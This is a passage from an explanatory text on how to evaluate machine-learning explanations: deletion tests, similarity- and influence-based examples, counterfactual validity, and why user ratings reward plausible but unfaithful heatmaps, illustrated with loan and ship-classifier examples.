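| great | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| funny | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The word "great" is almost sufficient for the prediction but isn't necessary, because "superb" adds the same amount to the model's score. The measurements of sufficiency and necessity are both correct. Deletion tests work best when features contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind the tests but don't endorse it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose.

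Deletion also produces unusual inputs, such as a one-word review or a photograph with a blacked-out patch, and the output may change only because the model's training data included nothing similar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that results depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. A developer who reports only that a heatmap "passed a faithfulness test" therefore leaves out most of the information readers need to interpret the result.

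### Similar cases and influential cases

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) applied the randomisation test to example-based explanations. They ranked the training cases by similarity to a new case, once with a trained network and once with a random one. If the choice of examples depends on what the network learned, the two rankings should be nearly unrelated.

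They added two tests of plausibility. The most similar case should belong to the class that the network predicted, and it should also belong to the same subclass. For instance, if a network only separates animals from vehicles, the example for a cat should be a cat and not a frog. They compared 14 ways of measuring similarity on images, text and tables. Five of them illustrate the pattern:

| What the program compares | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
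|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs (cosine) | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Last hidden layer (cosine) | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| All hidden layers (cosine) | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Weight gradients (cosine) | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Comparing raw inputs fails automatically because it doesn't use the network. The method in the second row is close to that of Jeyakumar and colleagues, except that they used the last convolutional layer.

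The influence function doesn't measure resemblance. It estimates how much the network's error on the new case would grow if a given training case had been missing from the training data. To do this, it uses weight gradients, which show how the error on a case changes with each of the network's weights. (The gradients in a saliency map concern the input instead.)

In the loan model, the training cases that most resemble an applicant may not be the ones that most influence the prediction. A case's weight gradient is its inputs multiplied by p − y, where p is the predicted probability of acceptance and y is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a refused one. Suppose the training data include someone with income 13 and debt 2 whom the bank refused on suspicion of fraud. The model's predicted probability of acceptance for this person is close to 1, so the error is large and the gradient is about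 (13, 2). The earlier refused applicant with income 2.8 and debt 2.1 has a gradient of only about (0.84, 0.63).

One measure Hanawa and colleagues tested is the dot product of each of these gradients with the new applicant's, (1.13, 0.76). The suspected fraudster scores about 16.2 and the similar applicant about 1.4. The measure therefore ranks a rich person who has almost nothing in common with the new applicant as the most relevant past case. Influence functions adjust this product but have the same weakness. On photographs, they kept selecting the same few training images with extreme gradients, whatever the new image showed. The cosine does not depend on the length of the gradients, so it ranks the similar applicant higher.

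Hanawa and colleagues recommend against measures that fail the class tests, because users who are shown a dog as the reason for a "cat" prediction will think the model is broken. This makes sense when the goal is to show similar cases. But a developer looking for bad training data would want to find unusual examples, such as a suspected fraudster, rather than a typical applicant. The low scores of influence functions show that their examples look odd, which doesn't mean the examples are unfaithful to the model.

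The class test also favours programs that leave out counter-evidence. For the mountain dog labelled as a Gordon setter, a program that retrieved another mountain dog would fail, although a person checking the label needs exactly that photograph. The cosine of weight gradients does so well partly because it uses the labels. The loan applicant's accepted neighbour has an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.994, but p − y is negative for accepted cases, so the cosine of the gradients is −0.994. Seven of the 14 measures passed the randomisation test, and the recommended one stood out only on the plausibility tests.

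### What a valid counterfactual leaves open

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed input. If the prediction changes, the counterfactual is called valid, and it is literally true of the model. Some counterfactuals fail even this test. For example, about half of the edited Pacman pictures of Huber and colleagues didn't change the agent's move.

It may still be one of many. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a program that decides where to take a friend. If the day is hot, they go to the beach. If it is mild and the friend likes climbing, or freezing and she likes skiing, they go to the mountains. Otherwise they go to the cinema. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the program picks the mountains, and four single changes would each alter its decision:

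| Change | New decision | Rules out the mountains in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Hot instead of mild | Beach | Yes |
| Freezing instead of mild | Cinema | No |
| Reading instead of climbing | Cinema | Yes |
| Skiing instead of climbing | Cinema | No |

All four are valid, and each changes just one feature. Someone who is told only that a hot day would have led to the beach learns nothing about the role of climbing.

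The last column shows what Amgoud and Cooper call strong validity. Freezing weather changes this friend's decision, but a skier would still go to the mountains. A person could easily mistake the second counterfactual for a general rule, which is the kind of over-interpretation Xuan and colleagues observed. Better software can't remove the problem, because Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always supply a counterfactual that consists only of new values and is strongly valid.

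Checking validity doesn't exclude impossible cases either, such as the negative grade average that Wachter and colleagues' search produced. It also doesn't exclude changes that had no effect on the model's decision. If a counterfactual raises the loan applicant's income to £36,000 and also changes her postcode, the model accepts her, and she may wrongly conclude that her address counted against her. A developer can catch this by undoing each change separately and running the model again. This is quick with two features, but in an edited X-ray with thousands of altered pixels, it is much harder to decide what counts as one change.

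### Why a rating cannot detect an unfaithful explanation

Participants see the input, the explanation and usually the prediction, but not the computation that produces the prediction. Suppose two networks label the same photograph "ship" and participants see the same heatmap for both. The heatmap may be faithful to only one of the networks, but participants have no basis for rating it differently. They can judge how plausible an explanation is, so their ratings are evidence of faithfulness only where plausibility and faithfulness coincide.

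They do coincide when a network works the way people expect. They separate when it has learned something odd, which is when a faithful explanation would be most useful. Imagine a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them:

| Explanation | Relation to the classifier | How it looks to a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap marking the water | Faithful | Wrong |
| Heatmap marking the hull | Unfaithful | Right |
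| Similar photographs of ships at sea | Really similar to the network, but silent about why | Right |
| Same ship on grass, now labelled "lorry" | Valid, and shows the fault | Strange |
| Lorry on a road, labelled "lorry" | Valid, but hides the fault | Right |

The explanations that look right hide the problem. Every similar photograph contains both a hull and water, so a viewer will naturally assume the classifier relied on the hull. Similar photographs would reveal more if the classifier called a duck on a pond a ship, because the duck and the retrieved ships would have only the water in common. In the last row, the hull and the water change together, so the picture doesn't show which change mattered.

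A viewer can't tell whether the map marks the water because the model is bad or because the explanation method is bad. The same problem applies to the heatmaps that lost votes for marking unexpected features, and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also mentions it. A developer could find out which is at fault by replacing the water with grass and checking whether the label changes.

The damage grows with the fault. Suppose people give 6 points to a map that looks right and 3 to one that looks wrong, and that the classifier relies on the hull in a share q of the photographs and on the water in the rest. A faithful method then averages 6q + 3(1 − q) points, while a method that always marks the hull averages 6. The unfaithful method leads by

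$$6 - \bigl(6q + 3(1-q)\bigr) = 3(1-q)$$

The lead is 0.3 points if the classifier uses the hull nine times out of ten, and 2.4 points if it uses the hull only twice out of ten. A study with more participants would only measure this lead more precisely. A developer who chose the higher-rated method would get the one that can never reveal the fault.

### What ratings can still measure

User ratings are still useful because only users can report that a page was too crowded or took too long to read, or that they wouldn't open the tool again. A complete list of a network's weights and activations would be perfectly faithful, but it would fail as an explanation because nobody could understand it. Löfström and colleagues sort the quality criteria from their fifteen surveys by whether they concern the model, the explanation or the user, with faithfulness under the explanation and satisfaction under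 the user. They argue that an evaluation needs to consider all three aspects separately.

Some people do know something about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that anyone able to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, but partial knowledge can be enough to reject one. An engineer who trained a network on black-and-white images knows that an explanation mentioning colour is false, even if she doesn't know what else the network uses. Her judgment is useful, but it depends on what she knows about the training, and a colleague without that knowledge couldn't reach it by studying the explanation more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite work showing that even experts trust explanations too readily.

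Prediction tests give much better evidence than ratings because they score participants against the model's real outputs. But they can miss misunderstandings. If the ship classifier relies on water, people who think it relies on hulls would still predict nearly all its outputs correctly on photographs of ships at sea. To detect their mistake, the researcher would have to include photographs of ships in dry dock and of open water without ships.

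### Whether plausibility should count at all

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* takes the strictest position and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct, so a system built to be plausible is designed for a different goal from its user's. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) extends the criticism to automatic scores that compare explanations with human knowledge, such as whether a heatmap falls on the labelled object. That knowledge is independent of the model, so a heatmap that faithfully highlights the water would also score poorly on these automatic measures.

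*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) argues that explanations should be both faithful and plausible, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful one may deceive people.

Part of this disagreement is about what "plausibility" means. The review connects it with both clarity, meaning that an explanation should be unambiguous, and agreement with what people expect. Hardly anyone objects to clarity, and a clear explanation can still contradict expectations. For example, a heatmap of the water can have a sharp outline and a legend and still surprise everyone who sees it. The harm comes from rewarding explanations for matching expectations. Acceptance is a weak argument for doing so,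 because people should not accept the ship classifier.

How an explanation should be judged also depends on its purpose. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application has to give the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that these must accurately reflect the basis of the decision. An applicant's satisfaction with the reasons does not affect whether they meet that requirement.

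A sensible compromise is to test faithfulness first and let people choose among the explanations that pass. This is easy for valid counterfactuals. The loan applicant, for example, can choose between an explanation based on paying off debt and one based on earning more. It is harder for heatmaps, since developers would first have to agree on which test to use and what score a method needs to pass.
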